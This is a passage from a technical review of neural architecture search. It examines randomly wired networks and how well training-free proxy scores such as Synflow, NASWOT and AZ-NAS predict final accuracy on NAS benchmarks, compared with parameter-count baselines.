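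That could also explain why Janik and Nowak found that long connections lower accuracy, while Bhardwaj and colleagues found that adding random skip connections raises it. The skip connections are the only shortcuts in Bhardwaj and colleagues' networks, but gradients in Janik and Nowak's networks can already bypass every convolution, so a long connection adds less. The same graph statistic may therefore predict better accuracy with one kind of node and worse accuracy with another.

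To test one cause directly, Janik and Nowak forced all the data in several graphs through a single connection each time the image resolution changed. Mean accuracy fell in all the comparisons they show. The networks of Xie and colleagues have such a bottleneck between each stage and the next, which may hide some of the differences between their random graphs.

In *Graph Structure of Neural Networks* (2020), You, Leskovec and colleagues studied irregular wiring within layers instead of between them. They divided the units of each layer into 64 groups and linked the groups in an undirected graph, using the same graph for every layer. Each group receives signals only from itself and its neighbours in the previous layer. A complete graph gives an ordinary fully connected layer.

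"Graph Structure of Neural Networks" trained five-layer networks on CIFAR-10, wired according to 3,942 different graphs, with five seeds per graph and nearly equal amounts of computation. Error varied fairly smoothly with two properties of the graph: the average path length between nodes, and the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of a node are also connected to each other. Error was lowest at intermediate values of both. The best graph had an error of 32.1%, compared with 33.3% for the complete graph, in which every node is connected to every other.

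The best of 3,942 results is partly due to luck, so a fairer comparison uses the average error in the region of graphs that did well across several architectures, which was 32.5%. On ImageNet, with 52 graphs and three seeds each for most architectures, the best graphs improved on the complete graph by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points.

Even that improvement may not come entirely from the shape of the graph. To keep the amount of computation equal, You and colleagues made layers wider when the graph had fewer connections, so networks built from sparse graphs also had more units. Accuracy dropped for the sparsest graphs, so width isn't the whole explanation, but comparing graphs with equal numbers of connections would better isolate the effect of shape.

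### From early training to final accuracy

A test of early training would be enough if networks that learn quickly at first also finish best. The best evidence that they do comes from You et al. Across their 52 graphs in ResNet-34, the error after three passes through ImageNet had a correlation of 0.93 with the error after 100. But three passes amount to about 15,000 weight updates, more than twice the longest run by Hanin and Rolnick, and the error was measured on held-out images, not on the training data. The result supports using short training runs as a predictor, but it is much weaker evidence for measurements made before the first update.

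The link is weaker in the experiments that measure how well networks fit their training data. The chain overtook a graph that had learned faster at first, and some networks with a very high NLC fitted every training image but generalised badly.

The theory's most accurate predictions concern whether learning starts in plain networks that are often very narrow and train only briefly. Varying one property at a time can rule out size as an explanation, as the five width patterns do. It also lets researchers choose differences large enough to cause failure. Among networks that all train successfully, the differences at initialisation may be much smaller, and the same measurements may be of little use for predicting which network will be the most accurate.

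## Rank correlation with final accuracy on architecture benchmarks

Researchers can use architecture benchmarks to test whether the scores can rank networks that mostly train without trouble. They only have to compute a score for each architecture and correlate the scores with the stored accuracies, so one test can cover a whole search space.

The random initial weights barely affect the rank correlation when this many networks are scored. Abdelfattah and colleagues scored all 15,625 NAS-Bench-201 cells with five random seeds, and the Spearman's rho of each score varied by less than 0.01. Batch size and bias initialization had larger effects. Increasing the batch from 32 to 512 images lowered GraSP's rho from 0.51 to 0.38, and starting all biases at zero raised Fisher's from 0.36 to 0.51.

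### Early results and the size baseline

On CIFAR-10 in NAS-Bench-201, Abdelfattah and colleagues found a rho of 0.74 for Synflow, 0.58 for both the gradient norm and SNIP, 0.48 for GraSP and 0.36 for Fisher. Jacobian covariance reached 0.73. This early score by Mellor and colleagues measures how differently the network responds to small changes in different images. A majority vote among Synflow, Jacobian covariance and SNIP did best, at 0.82.

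For comparison, they also trained every network with smaller images, fewer channels and only 20 passes through the data. Ranking by the resulting accuracy gave a rho of only 0.61, though better settings raised it to about 0.80. The vote matched the higher figure using only three batches of images, which explains much of the early enthusiasm for training-free scores.

Correlations were much weaker on NAS-Bench-101, where the wiring varies more freely. GraSP had the highest at 0.45, followed by Jacobian covariance (0.38) and Synflow (0.37), while the gradient norm had 0.20.

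Their tables don't include parameter count, so readers can't tell from them whether the scores correlate better with accuracy than parameter count does. Ning, Tang and colleagues (2020) examined this question in *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures*. According to *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the 2020 study found that Synflow is essentially a smooth parameter counter and that many other scores also strongly favour large networks.

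*NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 scores on 28 tasks, using one codebase to rule out differences in implementation. Four of the scores were simple baselines, including parameter count and the number of arithmetic operations. No score did well on every task. NASWOT and the number of arithmetic operations had the highest correlations overall. SNIP and GraSP did well on NAS-Bench-201, but elsewhere they averaged below both parameter count and the number of arithmetic operations.

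The 28 tasks come from only five search spaces, so they amount to fewer than 28 independent tests. Krishnakumar and colleagues found that the same scores tend to do well on tasks from the same space. Good results on all three NAS-Bench-201 datasets are therefore closer to one success than to three. Only 6,466 of the 15,625 cells in NAS-Bench-201 are structurally distinct, and a network that can be written in several ways counts several times in the correlation.

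In their survey *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search*, Li, Hoang and colleagues (2023) ran their own experiments and similarly found that none of the scores they tested consistently correlated better with accuracy than the two size baselines did.

### The 2026 rerun on NAS-Bench-201

The most useful current comparison is from September 2026. Yang and colleagues compared 19 baselines on all 15,625 cells, against test accuracy after 200 passes through the data. They recomputed 17 of them and took the other two, including Fisher, from NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero. These are the values of Spearman's rho for the main scores:

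| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.483 | 0.488 | 0.440 |
| SNIP | 0.614 | 0.619 | 0.539 |
| TE-NAS (NTK-based) | 0.735 | 0.717 | 0.685 |
| NASWOT | 0.742 | 0.767 | 0.768 |
| **Parameter count** | **0.753** | **0.728** | **0.691** |
| Synflow | 0.769 | 0.761 | 0.747 |
| ZiCo | 0.783 | 0.797 | 0.789 |
| AZ-NAS | 0.913 | 0.900 | 0.877 |
| MeCo | 0.915 | 0.895 | 0.848 |

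Parameter count beats the gradient norm, SNIP and TE-NAS on all three datasets, even though it is a very coarse measure here. It depends only on how many of the cell's six connections carry a 3×3 convolution and how many a 1×1, so it takes just 28 different values across the whole benchmark and gives hundreds of cells the same score.

AZ-NAS and MeCo are clearly better. AZ-NAS reaches a Kendall's tau of 0.741 on CIFAR-10, which means it orders about 87% of pairs of networks correctly. The gradient norm's tau of 0.355 corresponds to about 68%, where guessing would give 50%. AZ-NAS has an advantage over the other scores in the table because it includes the number of arithmetic operations as one of its four components.

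Yang and colleagues also built CoRA-Rank, a training-free ranking that adds up the logarithms of an architecture's ranks on parameter count, Synflow, Jacobian covariance and two components of AZ-NAS (expressivity and trainability). Its rank correlation with final accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 0.938. Most of the recent progress on this benchmark has therefore come from combining measurements, with MeCo as the main exception.

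Small differences between correlations from different papers mean little. For the same dataset, Zhou and colleagues and Yang and colleagues report, respectively, 0.438 and 0.483 for the gradient norm, 0.892 and 0.913 for AZ-NAS, 0.799 and 0.753 for the number of arithmetic operations, and 0.103 and 0.386 for the Zen score. Yang and colleagues note that some published figures use validation accuracy instead of test accuracy, a sample of 1,000 networks instead of all of them, or Kendall's tau instead of Spearman's rho.

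Results also depend on the implementation. Yang and colleagues found that one existing implementation of GradSign averages where it should sum, which reverses the ranking. They also could not reproduce the published AZ-NAS figure for the reduced ImageNet with the released code. Their own numbers look stable, since nine of the scores were within 0.009 of a separate run on different hardware. They have an interest in their own method doing well, but less interest in how the older scores compare with each other.

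### Varying the width and varying the wiring

Yang and colleagues then applied the scores to other search spaces. They averaged their figures for NAS-Bench-201 and the NATS-Bench size space over three datasets, and those for TransNAS-Bench-101 over three tasks: recognising objects, recognising scenes and solving jigsaw puzzles.

| Score | NAS-Bench-201 (wiring) | NAS-Bench-101 (wiring) | TransNAS-Bench-101 (wiring) | NATS-Bench size space (width) |
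|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.724 | 0.397 | 0.510 | 0.824 |
| Arithmetic operations | 0.724 | 0.397 | 0.522 | 0.512 |
| Synflow | 0.759 | 0.344 | 0.555 | 0.891 |
| Gradient norm | 0.470 | 0.188 | 0.461 | 0.488 |
| SNIP | 0.591 | 0.208 | 0.521 | 0.735 |
| NASWOT | 0.759 | 0.309 | 0.469 | 0.488 |
| TE-NAS | 0.712 | 0.296 | 0.295 | 0.205 |
| Zen | 0.382 | 0.612 | 0.585 | 0.835 |
| ZiCo | 0.790 | 0.621 | 0.568 | 0.841 |
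| AZ-NAS | 0.897 | 0.676 | 0.608 | 0.756 |
| MeCo | 0.886 | 0.595 | 0.55 | −0.891 |

Scores that track network size do best where only the width varies, while scores that depend on structure do best where the wiring varies. AZ-NAS has a rho 0.10 to 0.28 higher than parameter count in the three wiring spaces but 0.07 lower in the size space. Synflow has the highest rho in the size space but falls below parameter count on NAS-Bench-101.

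This makes sense given how the spaces are built. Architectures in the size space differ only in capacity. NAS-Bench-201 fixes the number of channels, and two cells with the same number of convolutions can still differ in how the signal reaches those convolutions.

The two size baselines also differ in the size space, where the correlation with final accuracy is 0.824 for parameters but only 0.512 for arithmetic operations. A convolution uses each weight once per image position, so a weight in the first stage, where the feature maps measure 32×32, adds 16 times as much arithmetic as one in the last stage, where they measure 8×8. Widening the last stage therefore adds many parameters but little arithmetic. In NAS-Bench-201 the same cell appears in every stage, so the two counts rise and fall together. *ZAPS* (Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.996 between them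 there. In a space where width varies, whether a predictor beats "the size baseline" depends on which count the researchers chose.

The crossover is less consistent than described. Yang and colleagues present NASWOT as a typical structural score, but it outperforms parameter count in only one of the three wiring spaces. The Zen score is weak on NAS-Bench-201 and strong in the size space, as expected of a size-like score, but it is also among the best on NAS-Bench-101.

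Yang and colleagues conclude that no single score robustly beats the size baselines in both kinds of space. ZiCo seems to be an exception in their results, since it is ahead of both baselines on all ten combinations of search space and dataset. However, its smallest lead over parameter count, 0.005 on CIFAR-100 in the size space, is well within the noise from sampling 3,000 networks, so it is fair to doubt that ZiCo's advantage is robust there.

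The TransNAS-Bench-101 column is the least reliable because it mixes results from different sources. Yang and colleagues took most of the older scores from NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero, which covers all 4,096 cells, and computed newer ones on 3,000 cells. MeCo's 0.55 comes from its original paper, and Yang and colleagues got only 0.28 when they tried to reproduce it. They also recomputed a selection of scores on one sample for the object task, where AZ-NAS had a rho of 0.631 and parameter count had 0.464, so the lead of AZ-NAS doesn't depend on the mixture of sources.

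### Spaces with freer wiring

NAS-Bench-101 is the most relevant of these spaces to randomly wired networks. Most of the scores in the table do worse on it than parameter count, which has a rank correlation of only 0.397. Only AZ-NAS, ZiCo, Zen and MeCo do substantially better than parameter count.

Even the sign of some weaker results is uncertain. Yang and colleagues report absolute values throughout, so a score that ranks networks backwards looks as good as one that ranks them correctly. They do note that MeCo correlates negatively with accuracy in the size space, and the table above shows that value as negative. For Fisher on NAS-Bench-101 they report 0.368, while *FENAS* (2026) reports a tau of −0.190 and Abdelfattah and colleagues found a rho of +0.26. Someone using Fisher on a new space of irregular networks would not know in advance whether to prefer high or low values.

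A score with the wrong sign also damages any ranking that includes it. CoRA-Rank compares each score with the average ranking of the others and drops it if they clearly disagree. On NAS-Bench-101, this removes Jacobian covariance and raises rho from 0.628 to 0.664, without using any accuracies. The method can fail if most of the scores are wrong together.

Other recent scores have higher published correlations on NAS-Bench-101. *FENAS* reports a tau of 0.520 for NEAR, and Zhou and colleagues report a rho of 0.75 for InTrain. These figures are hard to compare with those from the rerun. Parameter count has a tau of 0.43 in Zhou and colleagues' test, which is higher than its rho of 0.397 in the rerun. Since tau is normally lower than rho on the same data, the two papers must have used quite different samples or procedures.

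Parameter count does well in the DARTS space, although the wiring varies there too. On 3,000 DARTS cells, Yang and colleagues found a rho of 0.508 for parameter count, 0.477 for AZ-NAS and 0.193 for Synflow. AZ-NAS's expressivity component did better alone, at 0.578. A model predicted the accuracies in this space, but the figures still show that varying the wiring doesn't guarantee that a structural score will beat parameter count. Synflow's low value is also odd for a score that supposedly just counts parameters.

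*Bi-EZP* (2026) tested AZ-NAS on five such spaces, including DARTS, and found a tau between 0.37 and 0.45. AZ-NAS has a tau of around 0.7 on NAS-Bench-201.

Yang and colleagues got consistently high correlations only by adding some training. Their second method, CoRA-Refine, trains about 6% of the networks for about 15% of the usual schedule, which takes roughly 1% of the compute needed to train them all. It uses these early results to estimate the errors in the training-free ranking, then corrects the ranking of the remaining networks. Rho rises to 0.946 on NAS-Bench-201, 0.715 on NAS-Bench-101, 0.786 on TransNAS-Bench-101 and 0.894 in the size space. The largest gain is in the size space, where CoRA-Rank alone reached 0.747, a lower correlation than parameter count achieved.

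### What a correlation of 0.75 can hide

A high rho doesn't require fine distinctions. Suppose a score sorts networks perfectly into groups of increasing accuracy but orders the networks within each group at random. If group $i$ contains a fraction $p_i$ of a large collection, then

$$\rho \approx 1 - \sum_i p_i^3$$

If a score places every network in the correct half of the ranking but orders each half at random, its expected rho is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, almost exactly the result for parameter count on CIFAR-10. With thirds instead of halves, the expected rho is 0.89, close to the average for AZ-NAS. A score could therefore match AZ-NAS on rho while ordering the networks in the top third at random.

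Real scores don't divide networks so neatly into groups, and AZ-NAS orders slightly more pairs correctly than the three-group score would (a tau of 0.74 against 0.67). But the calculation shows that a rho of 0.75 or 0.9 is little evidence of how well a score ranks the networks that matter most in a search.

Identifying the obviously broken networks accounts for only part of a high correlation. In NAS-Bench-201, 341 cells are missing so many connections that no route leads from input to output, and 729 contain no convolution. Together these are about 1,000 cells, or 6.4% of the benchmark. If they were the 1,000 worst cells, a score that put them at the bottom and ranked everything else at random would have a rho of about 0.18. The rest of the correlation has to come from telling mediocre networks from good ones, which is more useful but still doesn't identify the best.

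In the worst case, even a nearly perfect correlation permits a terrible choice. If a score puts the worst of 15,625 networks first and orders all the others perfectly, its rho is 1 − 6/15,626, or 0.9996. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, proves a general result of this kind for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation $r$ between an evaluator's scores and real outcomes. With $K$ candidates, the correlation can rule out the worst possible choice only if

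$$1 - r^2 < \frac{2.92}{K}$$

For 15,625 candidates, $r$ would have to exceed 0.9999. Viola stresses that this is a bound on what could happen, not a probability. A typical score with a high correlation will do much better than the bound, but the correlation alone doesn't establish that.

### The best few percent

Abdelfattah and colleagues checked how well a score ranks the best networks by computing its correlation with final accuracy among only the most accurate 10%. They also counted how many of these networks were in the top 10% by score. A random ranking would place about one in ten of them there.

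| Score | NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-10: rho, all | rho, best 10% | Share found | NAS-Bench-101: rho, all | rho, best 10% | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | −0.38 | 30% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2% |
| SNIP | 0.58 | −0.38 | 31% | 0.16 | −0.01 | 3% |
| GraSP | 0.48 | −0.37 | 30% | 0.45 | −0.01 | 26% |
| Fisher | 0.36 | −0.38 | 5% | 0.26 | 0.07 | 3% |
| Synflow | 0.74 | 0.18 | 46% | 0.37 | 0.14 | 23% |
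| Jacobian covariance | 0.73 | 0.17 | 25% | 0.38 | 0.08 | 2% |

Among the best networks on CIFAR-10, gradient norm has a rank correlation of −0.38 with final accuracy, so networks with larger gradient norms tend to be less accurate. This group contains over 1,500 networks, so the correlation is far too large to be due to chance. The correlation is much weaker on CIFAR-100 (−0.09) and slightly positive on the reduced ImageNet (0.13).

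Rank correlation inevitably drops somewhat among networks with similar accuracies. If score and accuracy followed a joint Gaussian distribution, an overall rho of 0.74 would fall to about 0.4 within the top 10%, and 0.58 would fall to about 0.3. Synflow has 0.18, 0.42 and 0.55 on the three datasets, so its average drop is about as expected. The gradient norm's correlation drops much more.

On NAS-Bench-101, four of the six scores identify only 2% or 3% of the best networks, which is far worse than chance and hard to reconcile with the positive correlations in the same row. These correlations may really be negative, with their signs lost, which would match the *FENAS* result for Fisher. Or these scores may order most of the space correctly but put the wrong networks at the very top.

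On NAS-Bench-201, a score can correlate well with accuracy overall and still miss the best networks. Touayouch and colleagues found that NASWOT had the highest correlation of 13 scores on CIFAR-10, at 0.775, but its 200 highest-scoring networks included none of the 100 most accurate. Picking 200 networks at random would find one or two of them. Synflow's top 200 contained 22, despite its lower overall correlation. On CIFAR-100, NASWOT's top 200 contained 7 of the 100 most accurate networks and Synflow's contained 36.

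Combining scores didn't help here. Touayouch and colleagues added up the ranks from Synflow, Jacobian covariance and SNIP, the three scores in Abdelfattah and colleagues' vote, and the top 200 again contained none of the 100 best networks. Multiplying the ranks from all 13 scores gave the same result. So the combination that raised the correlation over the whole space lost the one useful property Synflow had among the top-ranked networks.

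Size doesn't identify the best networks either. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison for the top 5% of networks and found that the correlation dropped sharply for both size baselines and nearly every score. The exception was the Zen score on NAS-Bench-201, whose correlation was already weak. Training noise explains some of the drop, but it doesn't explain why NASWOT finds fewer of the best networks than random choice would.

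### A narrow set of tests

The rerun's main comparison covers only small convolutional networks for image tasks, mostly built from repeated cells. Scores can behave quite differently on other collections of networks. Abdelfattah and colleagues scored about 50 published networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and about 200 for ImageNet. GraSP and Jacobian covariance failed on these, although Jacobian covariance had been one of the two best single scores on NAS-Bench-201. The researchers suggest that Jacobian covariance works for comparing similar networks but not unrelated ones.

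Li and colleagues tested 200 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and both size baselines correlated better with accuracy than the training-free scores did. Within a single family of designs, such as ResNets of different depths and widths, several scores and both size baselines had a rho above 0.9. This is an easier test because networks in the same family differ mostly in size.

*PrototypeNAS* (2026) evaluates four scores on a space of very small networks for microcontrollers. The scores sometimes correlated negatively with accuracy on one dataset while working well on another. The paper still recommends combining scores rather than counting arithmetic operations.

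The benchmarks also train every network with the same recipe. A score's correlation with final accuracy could therefore fall if it ranks highly a network that would train well at a different learning rate, or rise if it ranks highly networks that happen to suit the standard one.

Researchers usually develop a score on the same benchmarks they later test it on. They can try several formulas, inputs and ways of combining layers, then publish the version that correlates best. LIBRA uses known accuracies to choose its scores. Its rank correlations in the rerun are high in all four spaces, between 0.667 and 0.878, but Yang and colleagues rightly treat them as an upper limit rather than a fair training-free result.

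SWAP is the clearest case of a published result that another study couldn't reproduce. Its size-adjusted version had a reported rho of 0.77 on NAS-Bench-101, but Yang and colleagues got 0.40, slightly less than the 0.44 they got without the adjustment. They attribute this to the adjustment, which can add only as much information as size has about accuracy. In their sample, size correlated with accuracy at a rho of 0.40.

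Parameter count's rank correlation falls from 0.724 on NAS-Bench-201 to 0.397 on NAS-Bench-101, although nobody tuned it. This weakens the case that the general drop between the two benchmarks is due to tuning. AZ-NAS's correlation also falls, but its lead over parameter count grows from 0.17 to 0.28. NASWOT goes from 0.04 ahead of parameter count to 0.09 behind it.

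## Tests of why the scores fail

A score may correlate weakly with accuracy on a benchmark for several reasons. It may measure the wrong property of the network, or depend on the particular weights and images used to compute it. The theory behind it may not apply to real networks. The benchmark's accuracies may also be misleading, since they come from a single training recipe. Several studies test these explanations by changing one factor or holding it fixed.

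### Scores that count operations

Krishnakumar and colleagues correlated their 13 scores with four simple counts: parameters, skip connections, operations in the cell, and convolutions minus pooling operations. In the DARTS space, parameter count has a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with the Zen score and 0.95 with NASWOT, but only 0.47 with accuracy. Both scores therefore rank large networks higher than their accuracies justify. Nine of the 13 scores also tend to fall as the number of skip connections rises, although that number has a weak positive correlation with accuracy (0.13).

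To correct a score $f$ for a count $b$, they divide one by the other:

$$f'(a) = \frac{f(a)}{b(a) + C}$$

Here $a$ is the architecture and $C$ is a constant. A small positive $C$ penalises high counts heavily, while a very large one leaves the ranking unchanged. Krishnakumar and colleagues tried three ways of choosing $C$. One brings the score's correlation with the count to zero, another matches it to accuracy's own correlation with the count, and the last maximises the correlation with accuracy. These are the resulting correlations with accuracy:

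| Score and benchmark | Count | Original | Bias removed | Bias matched | Best $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synflow, NAS-Bench-201 (CIFAR-100) | operations in cell | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Synflow, NAS-Bench-201 (reduced ImageNet) | operations in cell | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Size of the weights, NAS-Bench-201 (CIFAR-10) | convolutions minus pooling | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
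| NASWOT, DARTS | convolutions minus pooling | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Arithmetic operations, DARTS | skip connections | 0.43 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.43 |

Removing the size bias entirely made every score worse. Larger cells tend to be more accurate, so a score that doesn't account for size loses useful information. Synflow did best on CIFAR-100 when its correlation with cell size was 0.35, the same as the correlation between accuracy and cell size.

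The improvements are small, at most 0.03. Choosing the best $C$ can hardly make the ranking worse, because a large $C$ reproduces the original ranking, but making that choice requires the accuracies of trained networks.

Some of the drop in correlation comes from the formula. The number of arithmetic operations already ranks DARTS networks with many skip connections too low, and dividing by the number of skip connections lowers them further unless $C$ is negative. Going by the published correlations, subtracting the linear effect of skip connections would instead raise the operation count's correlation with accuracy from 0.43 to about 0.51. For NASWOT, subtraction would leave a correlation of about 0.22 instead of 0.03. The experiment therefore shows that size is informative, but it exaggerates how much correlation a score loses when the effect of size is removed.

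A correlation over the whole benchmark can also hide a bias. On NAS-Bench-201, NASWOT has a correlation of only 0.06 with convolutions minus pooling. But *Surprisingly Strong Performance Prediction with Neural Graph Features* (Kadlecová, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) found that NASWOT's scores form a separate cluster for each number of convolutions, with higher scores in the clusters with more convolutions. The paper left out cells with unreachable branches, whose extreme scores may have distorted the Pearson correlation.

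Within clusters of cells that have the same number of convolutions, the scores often fail. Most of them do not reliably rank cells with many convolutions. Jacobian covariance, for example, has a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.8 among cells with one convolution and 0 among cells with five. NASWOT loses most of its predictive power on the TransNAS-Bench-101 cells, where more convolutions don't bring better results, as would be expected if its success on NAS-Bench-201 came largely from counting convolutions.

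In *Graph Is All You Need?*, Huang, Pedapati and colleagues (2024) compared how often each operation appears in the 10% of NAS-Bench-201 cells that each score ranks highest and in the most accurate 10%. The total difference in frequencies, averaged over three datasets, was 0.22 for Synflow, 0.25 for NASWOT, 0.34 for Jacobian covariance and 0.52 for Fisher.

NASWOT had the strongest bias toward 1×1 convolutions, while the most accurate cells tend to use 3×3 ones. This follows from how NASWOT works, since a convolution in this benchmark adds the same number of ReLU units whatever its filter size. The bias may also help explain why none of the 100 best networks on CIFAR-10 were among NASWOT's 200 highest-scoring ones. Fisher had the strongest bias toward deleted connections.

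### Networks of equal size

A stricter test compares networks that all have the same number of parameters. For *Revisiting Training-free NAS Metrics* (2023), Yang, Yang and colleagues selected eight such groups from NAS-Bench-201, each with 135 to 1,602 networks. Networks in this benchmark that have equal parameter counts also have equal numbers of 3×3 and 1×1 convolutions. Those in a group therefore differ only in where the convolutions sit and in whether the other connections copy, pool or delete their input, which makes the experiment close to a test of wiring alone.

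In one test, 100 networks were drawn from a group and each score was used to choose one, and this was repeated five times. NASWOT's choices were the least accurate, worse even than networks chosen at random. Over the whole benchmark, NASWOT also had the highest correlation with parameter count of the three scores tested, with a Kendall's tau of 0.56, compared with 0.30 for the NTK condition number.

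A short training run can detect differences between the networks in these groups. Yang and colleagues trained each network for 50 steps on 100 images, then ranked it by its training loss and by how far the weights of its last layer had rotated. This ranking beat the training-free scores in all eight groups on all three datasets, mostly by more than one percentage point. Noise in the accuracies therefore can't fully explain why NASWOT fails.

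Measurements taken during training can also depend on network size. Among 50 fully trained networks of different sizes, the angle by which the weights of the earlier layers turned had a tau of 0.37 with accuracy, but among 50 networks of equal size, the tau was −0.09. For the last layer, the tau was −0.50 with different sizes and −0.25 with equal sizes, so about half of the correlation remained.

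One response is to design a score that provides information separate from network size. *Training-free Neural Architecture Search through Variance of Knowledge of Deep Network Weights* (2025) claims this for VKDNW, the score based on the entropy of Fisher eigenvalues. A user can then add parameter count without counting size twice.

### Predicting accuracy from the graph

If the scores mostly reflect simple properties of the graph, those properties should predict accuracy directly. Kadlecová and colleagues tested this with a set of graph features called GRAF, which includes the number of times each operation occurs, the shortest and longest paths from input to output, and the number of connections at the input, the output and the nodes in between. They computed the path and connection features separately for every subset of the operations. For example, the shortest path that uses only copy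 operations shows whether the input can reach the output unchanged.

They then trained a random forest to predict accuracy from these features. With 1,024 trained networks to learn from, GRAF predicted CIFAR-10 accuracy better than the 13 scores combined on NAS-Bench-101, NAS-Bench-201 and the DARTS space. With 32 or 128, it was slightly worse on NAS-Bench-201 and as good or better everywhere else. Computing the features takes well under a second per network and requires no weights or images, but the forest still needs trained networks as examples.

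Combining GRAF with the scores gave the best results on these three benchmarks, so the scores contain information that a random forest can't get from the graph features alone. On NAS-Bench-201, Jacobian covariance was the most important input.

The most important features differ between benchmarks. Jacobian covariance isn't among the ten most important inputs on NAS-Bench-101 or DARTS, although those networks also classify CIFAR-10 images. The numbers of connections at the nodes matter instead. The shortest path through copies is the most important feature for a TransNAS-Bench-101 task in which the network reconstructs its input image. A rule learned on one benchmark may therefore not transfer to another.

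The randomly wired networks of Xie and colleagues use the same operation at every node, so operation counts can't distinguish networks with equal numbers of nodes. Only path lengths and node connections could help tell them apart, and Janik and Nowak's random forest had limited success with such properties.

Huang and colleagues score networks by a single graph property, average degree, without training a predictor. They treat each channel as a node and connect two channels if a random convolution produces a positive response in the second when the first contains only ones. On NAS-Bench-201, average degree has a Spearman's rho between 0.77 and 0.80, about the same as NASWOT's.

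Average degree is probably close to a weighted count of convolutions. A copy links a channel to only one channel in the next layer, while a random 1×1 convolution links it to about half of them. A 3×3 convolution links it to somewhat more, because padding at the image's edges creates extra chances of a positive response.

Krishnakumar and colleagues give the best evidence for combining weak scores. They trained a boosted-tree model on 100 NAS-Bench-201 networks and tested it on 1,000 others. When the model's input was only a standard description of the architecture, its predictions had a rho of 0.640 with CIFAR-100 accuracy. Adding the 13 scores raised this to 0.908, and the scores alone gave 0.907.

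They infer that the scores contain nearly all the information in the architecture's description. That can't be literally true, because the description determines the architecture. More likely, the scores present the information in a form that lets a model learn from 100 examples, whereas the raw description would require far more. GRAF supports this reading, since it contains only properties of the graph and still improves on the scores.

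Krishnakumar and colleagues also report that each additional score substantially reduces the uncertainty about accuracy, even when they add the scores in random order. This evidence is weaker because they sort each score's values into 24 bins but use only 1,000 architectures. Three scores define 13,824 combinations of bins. Many combinations will contain a single architecture, so the estimated uncertainty would fall even if the third score were random.

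Touayouch and colleagues (September 2026) argue that weak signals can be useful because each score captures one aspect of an architecture. They feed the ranks from several scores into a predictor, along with structural features. A score that ranks networks poorly alone can still be useful to the predictor, but the predictor needs some trained networks.

### Seeds, batches and initialisation rules

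Each network's score may depend on the random seed even though the seed barely changed the rank correlations that Abdelfattah and colleagues measured on NAS-Bench-201. Random errors in 15,625 scores largely cancel out in a correlation, so the correlation can stay nearly the same even if the top-ranked network changes with every seed.

*W-PCA Based Gradient-Free Proxy for Efficient Search of Lightweight Language Models* (2025) computed scores for ten language models with ten weight seeds and ten batches of text. Every score fluctuated to some degree except parameter count, which doesn't depend on the values of the weights or the data.

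How much this matters depends on how different the networks are. If the true scores have variance $V$ across networks, each measurement adds independent noise of variance $v$, and $r$ is the correlation between the true scores and accuracy, then averaging $k$ measurements gives

$$r_k = r\,\sqrt{\frac{V}{V + v/k}}$$

Suppose $r = 0.7$ and the noise has half the standard deviation of the true scores. A single measurement has a correlation of 0.63 with accuracy, and an average of four has 0.68. Among the best networks, the true scores may vary no more than the noise does. In that case, a single measurement keeps 71% of the true correlation and an average of four keeps 89%. Averaging is therefore most valuable for choosing among similar networks, but it can't raise the correlation above $r$. If a score ranks networks with the wrong operations too highly, averaging more draws won't correct that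 error.

A reported correlation can depend more on which networks are sampled than on their initial weights and inputs. *EZNAS* (2022) tested a score on 400 networks from each of several search spaces, using seven seeds. The correlation varied much less when the seed changed only the weights and inputs than when it also changed the sample of networks. Sampling error explains part of this difference, since an estimate from 400 networks has a standard error of nearly 0.03 when the true rho is 0.7.

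*Variation Matters*, a 2025 paper on this kind of variation, cites the original article on the Mann–Whitney test. The test suits the problem because it compares whole sets of measurements instead of two averages. For example, one can score networks A and B with five seeds each and count how many of the 25 pairs have A scoring higher. If the two networks have the same distribution of scores, the chance that either one scores higher in all 25 pairs is 2/252, or 0.8%. With three seeds each, the chance of such a sweep is 10%, so three seeds can't meet the usual 5% standard. A significant result in A's favor shows only that A reliably scores higher, and A could still be the worse network.

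Averaging over seeds also doesn't help if the initialisation rule is poorly chosen. In *Demystifying the Neural Tangent Kernel from a Practical Perspective*, Mok, Na and colleagues (2022) computed three NTK scores on NAS-Bench-201 under different rules. Two of them, the kernel's overall size and its mean entry, correlated with accuracy under the He and Glorot rules, but the correlation fell almost to zero with plain Gaussian weights. The third, the condition number, was more stable, probably because it doesn't depend on the overall size of the gradients.

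Mok and colleagues were surprised by this result, because NTK theory assumes Gaussian weights. But the theory also scales the weights to the width of each layer, so the problem may be the scale rather than the Gaussian shape. The batch normalisation setting also mattered. On NAS-Bench-201, the condition number generally did best with stored statistics, while the other two scores did better with statistics from the current batch.

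*pTNAS* (2024) found that its score worked best with He initialisation on two tabular datasets, and attributed this to its networks' use of ReLU. A published correlation therefore applies to a score with particular settings, and someone applying the score to a new kind of wiring has no benchmark for choosing those settings.

Scores also do better on some datasets than others. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because the scores are sensitive to the distribution of the data and the images in the sample. But changing the dataset also changes the networks' accuracies, so the comparison can't separate a change in the scores from a change in the accuracies they are supposed to predict.

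### Does the initial NTK describe training?

The NTK scores have the most developed theory, which makes it easier to test their assumptions. Mok and colleagues began by checking whether the early success on NAS-Bench-201 carried over to other benchmarks. They sampled 1,000 networks from each of several spaces and measured Kendall's tau with final accuracy. The last column shows a score of their own, which they compute after one pass through the training data:

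| Search space | Kernel size | Kernel mean | Condition number | Label-gradient alignment, one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 | −0.022 | −0.023 | 0.094 | 0.308 |
| DARTS | 0.234 | 0.062 | 0.145 | 0.408 |
| ENAS | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.162 | 0.416 |
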